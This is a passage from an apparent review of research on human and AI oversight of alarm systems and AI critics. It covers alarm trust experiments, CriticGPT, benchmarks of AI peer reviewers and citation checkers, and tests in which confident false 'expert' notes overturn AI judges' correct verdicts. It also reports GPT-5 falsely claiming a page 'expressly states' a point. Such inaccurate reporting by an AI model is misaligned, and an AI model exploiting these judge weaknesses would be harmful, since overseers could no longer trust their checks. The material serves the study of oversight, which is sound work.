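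The detector always caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the sound ones. Manzey and colleagues varied its precision, the share of alarms that were right, only by changing the share of containers that were faulty. When 5% of containers were faulty, 10% of the alarms were right, and when 81% were faulty, 90% were right. In three other groups, precision was 30%, 50% and 70%. Every student first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw the exact numbers of right and wrong alarms. In the experiment itself, a right decision about a container earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and a correct order earned 1.5. Part of the students' pay depended on their points.

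The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. Since they lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake, the best policy was to rework every flagged container if precision was above 50% and none if it was below. At exactly 50%, the choice made no difference. In the two groups with the highest precision, 16 of the 21 students responded to almost every alarm. Of the 35 students in the other three groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to all of them.

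People often respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were right but much more slowly when only 25% were. Under these payoffs, ignoring the alarms was the best policy when 10% or 30% of them were right and lost nothing at 50%, although researchers usually treat the cry-wolf effect as a failure. Ignoring alarms also left more time for orders, and the three low-precision groups sent more orders.

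The same behaviour would be a serious mistake if missing a fault did far more harm than a needless repair. This is true of the irreversible release, where the overseer should act at anything above 2%. For such cases, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm, so that the operator doesn't have to decide. Pilots usually have such a rule for the cockpit system that warns of a collision with another aircraft.

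### Probability matching

The 16 students who responded to only some alarms used a policy that loses points. All the red lights looked the same, so a student who chose which ones to act on was guessing. Suppose 30% of alarms are right. Someone who ignores them all decides correctly 70% of the time, while someone who acts on a random 30% of them decides correctly only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Psychologists call the second policy probability matching, because the share of alarms people respond to matches the share that are right.

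Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding mental and manual task and sounded alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, and about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

Manzey and colleagues found less matching. Only 21 of their 56 students responded to some alarms and ignored others, and most of those responded more often than matching would predict. They acted on an average of 20% of alarms when 10% were right, and on 66% when half were right. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm completely and settled on a compromise.

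At low precision, the group average combined students who ignored nearly every alarm with a few who responded often. The average response rate was close to the alarm's precision, so it looked like matching. The same could happen with critiques. If a team accepts 30% of a critic's critiques, each reviewer may be accepting about 30%, or a few reviewers may be accepting nearly all of them while the rest ignore the critic. In the second case the team needs to agree on a policy, but the overall acceptance rate wouldn't show which case it is in.

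Accepting 30% of critiques can also be sensible because critiques, unlike red lights, differ from one another. A reviewer who accepts three of ten may have picked the three that are right. To find out, someone has to check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected critiques. If both groups are right equally often, the reviewer is guessing, like the students.

### When people could check

In the second experiment, 80 new students had a "check" button that opened an image showing for certain whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't work on orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody in the two groups with the lowest precision ignored more than 90% of alarms, and only two people ignored more than half in the second block of 100 containers.

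Instead, students in those groups checked almost every alarm, although most checks showed that the alarm was false. When 90% of alarms were right, students most often acted without checking. Their decisions about alarms were therefore more accurate when the alarms were less reliable, with 98% correct at 10% precision and 87% correct at 90% precision.

Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking, but they don't calculate how much checking would have been best. The scoring allows a rough estimate. A wrong decision loses 2 points instead of earning 2, so the loss from ignoring a correct alarm (L) and the loss from a needless fix (F) are both 4 points. In the first experiment, students with low-precision alarms sent about 75 orders per 100 containers, or a little over a tenth of a point per second. An eight-second check therefore loses about 1 point in orders (c). The thresholds c/L and 1 −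 c/F are about 25% and 75%, so an overseer trying to maximize points would ignore the alarms that are 10% likely to be right, act on those that are 90% likely, and check the rest.

The third and fourth experiments, with 60 students each, increased the points students gave up by checking. In the third, a check covered two measurements and took about 14 seconds, in which a student could have earned about 1.8 points from other work. With these payoffs, a check can never be worth more than 2 points, so checking was worthwhile only when precision was close to 50%. In the fourth, students also had to replace the coolant in the plant, which earned 7.5 points each time. They earned roughly 45% more from their other work than students in the first experiment had earned from orders alone, so an eight-second check meant giving up about 1.5 points and was worthwhile only when precision was between about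 37% and 63%.

The table compares the best choice with what students most often did. "Mix" means responding to some alarms and ignoring others.

| Experiment | | 10% right | 30% right | 50% right | 70% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Best | Ignore | Ignore | Either | Act | Act |
| | Students | Ignore | Ignore or mix | Mix | Act | Act |
| 8-second check | Best | Ignore | Check | Check | Check | Act |
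| | Students | Check | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| 14-second check | Best | Ignore | Ignore | Check | Act | Act |
| | Students | Check | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| 8-second check, extra task | Best | Ignore | Ignore | Check | Act | Act |
| | Students | Ignore | Check | Check | Act | Act |

Nearly doubling the length of a check reduced checking only slightly, and by about the same amount in every group. The extra task had a larger effect. With it, students ignored most alarms when 10% were right, and three of the twelve in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were right, students acted on most alarms without checking. Their most common choice was the best one in every group except the one where 30% of alarms were right. By this estimate, the busier students were using their time better, even though ignoring alarms had become common again.

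The estimate of how many points students lose per check could be too high. In the three groups with the lowest precision, students who could check sent about 14 fewer orders than those who couldn't. They lost about 21 points over forty or more checks, so each check may have lost them only about half a point. The lower threshold would then be about 12%, and checking alarms that are 90% false would be only slightly wasteful. However, the half-point figure comes from comparing two different groups of students, whose maximum bonuses also differed.

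The second experiment gives stronger evidence that students weren't simply following the payoffs. Both mistakes lost the same number of points, so students should have been as ready to ignore an alarm that was 90% likely to be wrong as to act on one that was 90% likely to be right, however many points a check took. Instead, they checked almost all the alarms that were probably wrong and acted without checking on most of those that were probably right. If a check took 1 point, checking an alarm that was 90% likely to be wrong would be worthwhile only if a miss lost at least 10 points, rather than 4.

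Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have felt that missing a fault in a chemical plant was worse than the points implied. People may also find it easier to accept a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it. The first motive would be reasonable for overseers whose misses really are worse than their scoring implies, but the second would make them waste time on low-stakes critiques. A check that takes seconds can prevent the cry-wolf effect, but an overseer may then spend too much time confirming that a poor critic is wrong.

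### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm also affects what people do when it doesn't go off. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to take the action an alarm calls for, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as there is no alarm. A reviewer complies with an AI critic by fixing what it flags and relies on it by approving unflagged changes without reading them.

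Meyer had earlier argued that compliance (acting on an alarm) should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) on how often the absence of an alarm is right. If so, a critic that raises many false alarms but misses little would waste reviewers' time only on the work it flags. If false alarms also make reviewers trust the critic less when it flags nothing, they will start rereading unflagged work too, and the critic will save them even less time.

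Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how 32 students responded to unreliable alarms. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if its value left the safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm went off for all 40 failures, but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely, but it went off for only 8 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

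In the group with false alarms, silence always meant that nothing was wrong, so these students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm went off. Yet even before it did, they kept the target in place much less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm, whereas the group whose alarm missed failures did about as well as those without one. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses seem to damage only reliance.

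Another possible reason these students watched the gauge early is that their alarm went off in 72 of the 80 trials, and each time they had to read a difficult gauge to decide whether the alarm was right. Someone who expects to need the gauge might start reading it in advance, even if they fully trust the alarm when it is silent. Students with a perfect alarm never had to read the gauge.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, students in the three groups with the most reliable green lights all left containers with green lights alone, although between 50% and 90% of their alarms were false. But they had no way to check a green light, so they had nothing to gain by looking more closely. When students could check, they checked almost no green lights if 2% were wrong, but about 40% if 7% were wrong. The extra task cut the 40% to about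 9%. These experiments are also a weak test of the dispute, because changing the base rate changed the reliability of alarms and green lights together.

More false alarms can free up attention if they come with fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a display for aircraft that would pass too close. For one group of 12, the alarm gave as many false alarms as misses. For another 12, it had a lower threshold and gave four times as many false alarms as misses. The second group kept the cursor closer to the target, with an average error of 245 versus 274, and was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless ones. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain why the second improvement was so large.

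About 70% of the second group's alarms were still right, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit would hold at much lower precision. In Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group, only 56% of alarms were right. A developer who lowers a critic's threshold may therefore save reviewers time at first, because they can trust the critic more when it flags nothing, but lose that benefit as false alarms become more common. None of these experiments shows at what point this happens.

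### Alarms with several levels

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable a real problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988 and tested it on four people who were also doing another task. It helped them respond to alarms when the other task was difficult, but it didn't improve their performance on that task. An AI critic could similarly label its critiques "almost certain", "likely" or "possible".

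*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, describes an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey that also used the chemical plant. An ordinary alarm flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and 43% of those alarms were right. A three-level version, with a green light, a warning and a red alarm, flagged the same 68 but divided them into 16 red alarms, of which 88% were right, and 52 warnings, of which 29% were right. When people had no way to check, they responded to about 70% of the ordinary alarms. With the three-level version, they responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings.

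In another part of that experiment, people could check the alarms. Those with the ordinary alarm checked 92% of alarms and acted on 1% without checking. Those with three levels also checked 92% of the warnings, but they acted on 63% of the red alarms without checking. They made no more mistakes about containers than the first group and completed more orders. The levels saved time because people could skip many of the checks that were least likely to change their decision.

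Wiczorek and colleagues then added a four-level system, which split the warnings into amber and yellow. They compared all three systems, without checks, in an experiment with 44 students.

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were right | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
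| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-level alarm system and the most with the two-level system. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of faults they let through didn't differ clearly between the systems.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from reducing guesswork. Because the experiment penalized both kinds of error equally, the best policy was to act only on alerts that were more than 50% likely to be right. If students chose at random among alerts of the same level, the table implies about 35 wrong decisions per 100 containers with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. The best policy would have led to 29, 17 and 17. The fourth level therefore wouldn't have helped someone who followed the best policy, since acting on an amber warning was no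 better or worse than ignoring it. But it brought the students close to the best result, because they ignored nearly all the yellow warnings instead of acting on some at random.

#### Do people need the extra levels?

The students with four levels mostly acted on red and amber and ignored yellow and green, so they might have done just as well with an alarm that only went off for red and amber. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this with 60 students. They compared the same three systems with a stricter two-level system, 69% of whose alarms were right. On the numbers above, the stricter system misses about 7 of the 30 faulty containers in every 100, while the others miss only one.

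The strict alarm nevertheless gave the best results. Everyone who used it responded to its alarms and left the other containers alone, and they let through fewer faults than users of any other system. The other systems reported more faults, but their users ignored many of those reports. The four-level system came second in overall accuracy and clearly beat the ordinary alarm, while the three-level system's advantage over the ordinary alarm was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 14 students who used the four-level system, ten ignored most of the lower warnings and half treated the higher warnings like alarms.

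A critic should hide its less certain critiques if missing an error is no worse than a needless fix, as in this experiment. But if a miss is ten times as bad and nobody can check the warnings, the overseer should act on any warning with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being right, which includes every yellow warning. The 34 yellow warnings contain about 6 real faults. Ignoring them all is as bad as making 60 needless repairs, while acting on them all leads to only 28. The strict alarm would hide these faults, and the four-level alarm would report them at a level that most people ignore.

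The option to check may reduce this danger, since participants who could check did so for 92% of the warnings that were only 29% likely to be right. A critic for high-stakes work could also attach an instruction to each level, such as "check before release", so reviewers don't read "possible" as "safe to ignore". Zirk and colleagues suggest the four-level alarm as a compromise for cases where designers can't accept a system that leaves out real problems.

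#### Tests with rarer problems and harder checks

Levels also helped in an experiment with a lower share of correct alarms and a higher penalty for misses. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) gave 30 students several tasks resembling a pilot's. In each half-hour session, 100 alarms reported engine trouble, but only 18 were right. To check one, students had to turn to a second screen, at a right angle to the first, and call up the engine data. In one session, all the alarms were alike. In the other, the 16 alarms labeled "danger" were 88% likely to be right, and the 84 labeled "warning" were 5% likely.

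When the alarms were all alike, students checked 56% of the correct ones and 54% of the false ones, which is hardly better than chance. When the alarms had two kinds of label, students checked 80% of the correct ones and 27% of the false ones. The improvement on correct alarms was largest when the other tasks were most demanding.

Under the scoring rules, checking and fixing a real problem earned 3 points, while ignoring it lost 3. Checking a false alarm earned nothing overall, while ignoring it earned 1 point. Checking was therefore worthwhile if the alarm had more than a 1/7 chance (about 14%) of being right. Leaving aside the time lost on other tasks, students whose alarms were all identical should have checked every one, but they checked only about half. This is the opposite of the over-checking that Manzey and colleagues found, possibly because checking took the students away from more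 demanding work. When alarms were labelled, the best policy was to check every "danger" alarm and ignore every "warning", even though 4 of the 18 real problems were labelled "warning".

Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit from a third alert level in their cockpit experiments, and in the first experiment it made pilots slightly worse at keeping the cursor on target. Anything up to three miles away counted as a conflict, and the middle level covered aircraft that would pass three or four miles away. About half of these alerts were right, and they were also the hardest cases to judge. The label correctly marked them as doubtful, but the pilots still had to judge them. An overseer would have the same problem with a critic that labels most of its critiques "50% likely".

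### Differences between these alarms and critiques

The participants usually knew how reliable their alarm was. In the chemical plant experiment, they learned this from 100 practice decisions with immediate feedback, and their estimates were mostly close to the true figures even before they saw them. An overseer rarely gets such clear feedback.

Checks in the plant experiment were quick and always right. Lengthening them from 8 to 14 seconds made little difference, but that result is almost no guide to checks that take an hour and can still give the wrong answer. Real problems were also common in most of the experiments. If only 2% of containers had been faulty, the plant's detector would have had a precision of about 4%. That is still about twice Heelan's estimate for o3's reports on ksmbd, and less than half the lowest precision that Manzey and colleagues tested.

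The participants also had little to lose. In the comparison of two, three and four levels, a wrong decision cost a student 4 euro cents. A maintainer who could be blamed for a security hole might check more, or follow every alarm to avoid blame. Almost all of the participants were students, some of them student pilots, and their sessions lasted a few hours at most. The experiments can therefore show how people adapt to an alarm on the first day, but not how they respond after months of false alarms on a hospital ward or in a security team.

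The alarms in these experiments also came without written arguments, so people could judge a red light only by how often such lights had been right before. A critique gives reasons, which can help an overseer recognise a correct critique without a full check, but can also persuade them to accept a wrong one even when they know that only 10% of the critic's reports are right.

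## Experiments on AI critics and the people who use them

Unlike the alarm experiments, experiments with written critiques can test whether people and AI judges can tell a correct argument from a wrong one. They also measure how often AI critics are right and how much their accuracy depends on the kind of error they report.

### Early results with human reviewers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of stories and articles. Some reviewers also saw up to eight critiques from a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. These reviewers found about 50% more flaws than the others, in roughly the same time.

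The extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The writers judged every critique and accepted 71% of those from reviewers with help and 73% of those from reviewers without it. Precision barely changed, but reviewers with help wrote more critiques. Correct ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that wrong ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

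The reviewers also saw a score for each critique, which was the model's estimate of how likely it was to be valid and helpful. No group saw critiques without scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores helped. Saunders and colleagues found that models could often recognise a flawed answer without being able to write a critique that identified the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A critic's overall score for a piece of work may therefore contain information missing from its written critiques.

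Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, trying to choose bugs that an AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, but it also reported far more trivial or invented problems.

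### How CriticGPT's search works

CriticGPT's developers adjust the trade-off between real and invented problems through the bonus for each passage it criticises. This doesn't require retraining, because the bonus applies only at the end of a search that builds critiques one comment at a time:

1. The system forces the model to start by quoting a passage of the code and commenting on it. It generates four versions.
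2. A second model, trained to predict contractors' ratings, scores the versions, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system makes the model quote and criticise another passage in each of those two, again generating four versions of each.
4. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques. The system picks the one with the highest total of predicted rating and bonus.

Suppose a fifth comment would lower the predicted rating by 0.3. The system will choose the longer critique only if the bonus is more than 0.3. The bonus therefore sets how doubtful a comment can be before the system leaves it out. With the four bonuses that McAleese and colleagues tried, CriticGPT commented on an average of two, three, four or five passages.

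Contractors also received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. These teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, and reported fewer trivial or invented problems than CriticGPT alone. For the same number of such problems, the teams' critiques were more comprehensive than CriticGPT's at any setting of the bonus.

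Contractors using CriticGPT didn't remove every bad comment, since they still reported more trivial or invented problems than contractors working without it. The ratings combined trivial and invented problems, so they don't show how often a contractor believed an invented bug was real.

### A benchmark of AI peer reviewers

Researchers have since started to measure false alarms on unaltered work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning.

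The experiment used four copies of each paper, one of them unaltered. In each of the other three, a language model planted four errors: one in how the paper described a cited source, one in its numbers, one in its mathematics, and one general error, such as a contradiction between sections. Each type of error appeared in a subtle form in one copy, a clear form in another and a blatant form in the third. For example, a subtle general error changed "effect" to "affect", and a blatant numerical one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

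Twelve systems reviewed the papers:

- Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with almost 6,000 words of instructions
- Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, with the same two prompts
- three publicly available reviewers: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reviewed only the astrophysics papers, and two small models trained on or built for reviewing
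- Skepthical, the researchers' own system

Skepthical combines models from three companies. One part looks for general problems, while the others check equations with computer algebra, recalculate numbers with Python, and compare claims about cited papers with the papers.

The table shows the percentage of planted errors that four of the systems caught in the astrophysics papers. The first two had the long instructions.

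| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Code | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 | 53 | 50 | 51 | 41 |

In machine learning, GPT-5.5 caught 81% and Skepthical 77%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two small models caught less than 3% in both fields.

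Skepthical led on citations in astrophysics because it always read the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the other models already had better knowledge of the literature.

Instructions also affected whether Claude Code used its tools. With the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper, wrote a report and caught 29% of the errors. With the long instructions, it also wrote and ran 21 substantial Python scripts across the papers and caught 61%. So an overseer who knows that a critic can run code still needs to ask whether the critic ran any for this critique.

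#### How the researchers decided which critiques were right

Three AI judges from different companies compared each review with the list of planted errors and voted on whether the review had found them. If the judges were unsure or disagreed, another judge with access to the full paper decided.

It was harder to decide whether a critique of an unaltered paper was a false alarm, because published papers contain mistakes of their own. GPT-4.1 extracted the definite claims of error from each review. AI judges checked critiques of citations by reading the cited papers. GPT-4.1 turned critiques of numbers into calculations, which the system ran in Python. Skepthical's mathematics module checked all mathematical critiques, including those from rival systems. Three AI judges with access to the paper voted on general critiques. Each critique was labelled confirmed, false or ambiguous.

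False alarms were uncommon by this measure. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's critiques were judged false, except for the two small models. In machine learning, six of nine systems had fewer than 10% judged false. These percentages equal one minus precision, with ambiguous critiques counted as correct.

An overseer may have a lot to read even when few critiques are clearly false. Skepthical made 106 critiques of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. About three of the 106 were clearly false, but the benchmark doesn't show how many of the rest were important enough to justify a change.

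The percentage of critiques that are false alarms can also rise when the number of false alarms falls. For machine learning papers, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9, but they also reduced its total critiques from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. An overseer who wants to minimize the number of false alarms would prefer the long instructions, even though they lower the critic's precision.

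A shorter set of instructions, which mainly listed the four types of error, had a different effect. The table shows GPT-5.5's results with all three prompts.

| Prompt | Astrophysics: errors caught | Astrophysics: critiques false | Machine learning: errors caught | Machine learning: critiques false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| Short instructions | 69% | 17% | 76% | 21% |
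| Long instructions | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |

In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught the most errors with the short instructions but had by far the highest share of false critiques. In machine learning, the long instructions beat the short ones on both measures. A developer who tested prompts in only one field could therefore choose the wrong prompt for the other field.

### Why one confidence figure per critic is too coarse

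The overall percentages combine types of critique with very different false alarm rates. Across the systems built on leading models, the adjudicators judged 3% of general critiques false, compared with 30% of mathematical critiques in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematical critiques accounted for half of all false alarms in both fields.

Suppose a critic with these error rates produces 90 general critiques and 10 mathematical ones about machine learning papers. About 9 of the 100 are false, so an overseer who knows only the overall figure would treat every critique as 91% likely to be right. If the stakes are the same as for the production bug, the overseer should act without checking when a critique is more than 75% likely to be right, so they would act on all 100. But at most a third of the mathematical critiques are right, so the overseer should check those before acting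 on them.

A critic's confidence therefore needs to depend at least on the type of error and the field. If the critic doesn't state a separate confidence figure for each type of error, the overseer can keep a separate record for each. But dividing a record into many categories leaves few examples in each. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that a rate based on fewer than five critiques is unreliable.

The exact figures for mathematics are also uncertain, because Skepthical's own module classified which critiques were false. In the astrophysics reviews, that module's report identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that the full Skepthical system found. Checking a specific critique is easier than searching a paper for errors, but the module may still have rejected some correct critiques. It could also have been biased towards Skepthical, whose mathematical critiques partly came from the same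 module.

### Catching more errors and raising more false alarms

In two other tests from 2026, critics balanced misses against false alarms differently. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 language model configurations on citations in American court opinions and legal briefs. Each model was given a legal claim and the text cited for it, and had to decide whether the text supported the claim. To create errors, Verma replaced the cited case with a different one or changed only the page number.

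The models caught 93–100% of citations to a case from an unrelated document. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The wrong page usually discussed the same dispute, and the models often treated a related topic as support. For about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrongly claimed in its explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something.

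Verma then told the models to confirm that any quotation appeared on the page and that the page supported the specific claim. Every model caught more of the wrong pages but also wrongly flagged more of the sound citations. The table's last column shows how this would affect precision if 5% of citations in court opinions had the wrong page, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Precision if 5% are wrong |
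|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% | 32% → 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% → 66% | 11% → 23% | 15% → 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% | 21% → 10% |

The same instruction slightly improved Opus's precision, with almost no downside, but halved Gemini Flash's. With the instruction, Gemini Flash caught a third more errors but raised three times as many false alarms, which would be worthwhile only if missing a bad citation did much more harm than checking a good one.

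More capable critics can sometimes catch more errors without raising more false alarms. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, it caught 60% of the citations to wrong pages in court opinions instead of 49%, and its false alarms on sound citations fell from 16% to 13%. An ordinary text search could also help, because the quoted words were absent from the cited page in 92% of the errors with quotations that GPT-5 missed.

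#### Critics that rarely object

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether AI shopping and recommendation assistants notice, without being told to look, when a request rests on a faulty premise. For example, a user asks for a book with type larger than 12 points, but the assistant's data doesn't include type size. The assistant should say so instead of recommending a book and inventing its type size.

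On 400 pairs of sound and faulty requests, 11 models wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound ones and caught 49% of the faulty ones. If 5% of requests were faulty, about 83% of the models' objections would be right, but about 2.6% of the requests they accepted would still be faulty. An overseer should therefore take an objection from such a critic seriously, but treat the lack of one as only weak evidence that a request is sound.

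Across all 4,623 faulty requests, the models caught 77% of those that relied on unavailable information, but only 10% of those that left out something the assistant needed to know. If code reviewers also miss omissions much more often than bad statements, receiving few critiques about missing requirements would be only weak evidence that the requirements are complete.

The two tests produced different results partly because the researchers set them up differently. Verma asked for a verdict on every citation, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and left it to the models to raise any objections. Models that seldom object when they are trying to be helpful might flag much more if asked to look for faults.

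### How wrong critiques affect AI judges

An overseer with too many critiques might ask another model to judge them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a judge would reject a false claim when it could check the evidence itself. Four AI judges assessed whether other agents had completed tasks such as fixing software or reorganising a database. The judges could run code, inspect files and query databases.

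Each judge assessed each task three times without any outside opinion, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the task three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note gave no evidence, so it was more like a bare accusation than a detailed critique. It could also be a false assurance that faulty work was sound.

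The false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but deferred to the "expert" and failed the agent. When a false note misled one of the two Claude judges, the judge had first reached the correct conclusion in two thirds to three quarters of cases. These two judges were more likely to give in when they had investigated for longer.

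Similarly, in a debate experiment by Elasky and colleagues, judges who rejected correct solutions usually reasoned their way to the wrong verdict instead of skipping the work.

#### The effect of confident wording

Brown and colleagues then varied the wording of a note given to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note named one or more kinds of error, and the judge had to mark which kinds a failed attempt contained. The judge marked more errors when the note used "definitely" than when it used "likely", and fewest when it used "might". A claim from a domain expert had more influence than the same claim from another AI judge.

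This judge could examine the evidence, and how confidently a claim was worded had no connection to whether it was true. It therefore lacked the usual reason for paying more attention to confident claims, which is that they tend to be accurate. Hedging didn't remove the problem. In a separate test, a note whose author admitted only skimming the work still overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

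Notes worded as a request to check for an error influenced the judge much less than notes worded as a claim that the error was there. An overseer who passes critiques to an AI judge could therefore rewrite "this function leaks memory" as "check whether this function leaks memory". They could also record the judge's verdict before showing it the critique, then have a person look at any case where the verdict changes. Brown and colleagues didn't test either policy as a defence.

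One experiment tested a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. For Sonnet, the warning reduced the share of correct verdicts that false notes overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that correct notes fixed from 30% to 12%.

Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often the notes that contradict the judge are right. It prevents 13 mistakes for every 100 of these notes that are false, but loses 18 corrections for every 100 that are correct. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warning helps when fewer than about 42% of these notes are right. An overseer should therefore include it if the critic is noisy and leave it out if the critic is very precise. The warning may work less well in practice, because it was written by people who knew exactly what kind of misleading note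 the judge would see.

### How people respond to a confident accusation

An experiment on lie detection gives some indirect evidence about the people who use AI critics. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a simulated AI's verdict and confidence level. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the others, and the researchers told participants their AI's accuracy.

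People given the accurate AI were worse at telling true accounts from lies than the AI was alone. Participants gave a randomly chosen true account a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI. With the inaccurate AI, the figures were 57% for participants and 54% for the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants' ratings moved further from the AI's as the AI became more confident that someone was lying. The rating scale could explain some of this, since a person who always gives a moderate answer will be further from an extreme rating than from a mild one. But when the AI judged an account to be true, the gap stayed about the same as its confidence grew. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and find it socially risky to call someone a liar.

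The experiment can't show whether an AI's stated confidence helps people when it reflects how likely the AI is to be right. The researchers assigned the confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a less confident one. Participants therefore did no worse by ignoring the confidence, but they did do worse by overruling the AI, which was usually right.

The AI also gave no reasons, and accusing a person of lying is different from reporting a bug. Still, confident language moved these people away from an accusation and Claude Sonnet towards one. A developer who tests how a critic's wording affects AI judges can't assume that people will react the same way.

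### What planted errors leave out

Many planted errors contradict something else in the same work. If the abstract reports 140 galaxies and the rest of the paper reports 14, a careful reader can find the error without knowing any astrophysics. A researcher who makes a wrong assumption at the start may carry it through the whole paper, leaving no such contradiction.

The mix of errors is artificial too. Zubeldia and colleagues planted nearly equal numbers of each type they used, and excluded three types (missing controls, inadequate experiments and exaggerated importance) because those are hard to score. A critic that catches 70% of the planted errors might catch a much larger or smaller share of the errors that authors actually make.

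McAleese and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by also testing CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT made itself. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and usually more serious. But the natural ones were biased in another way, because the researchers knew only about those that a person had already spotted. Contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. Neither figure covers natural bugs that everyone missed, which are the ones an overseer most needs a critic to find.

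Some planted errors may also not be real errors. Three legal analysts who judged a sample of Verma's citations agreed with the intended answers only 84–88% of the time. Some altered citations may still have supported the claim by chance, and a model that correctly accepted them would have been scored as missing an error.

### What AI adjudicators can get wrong

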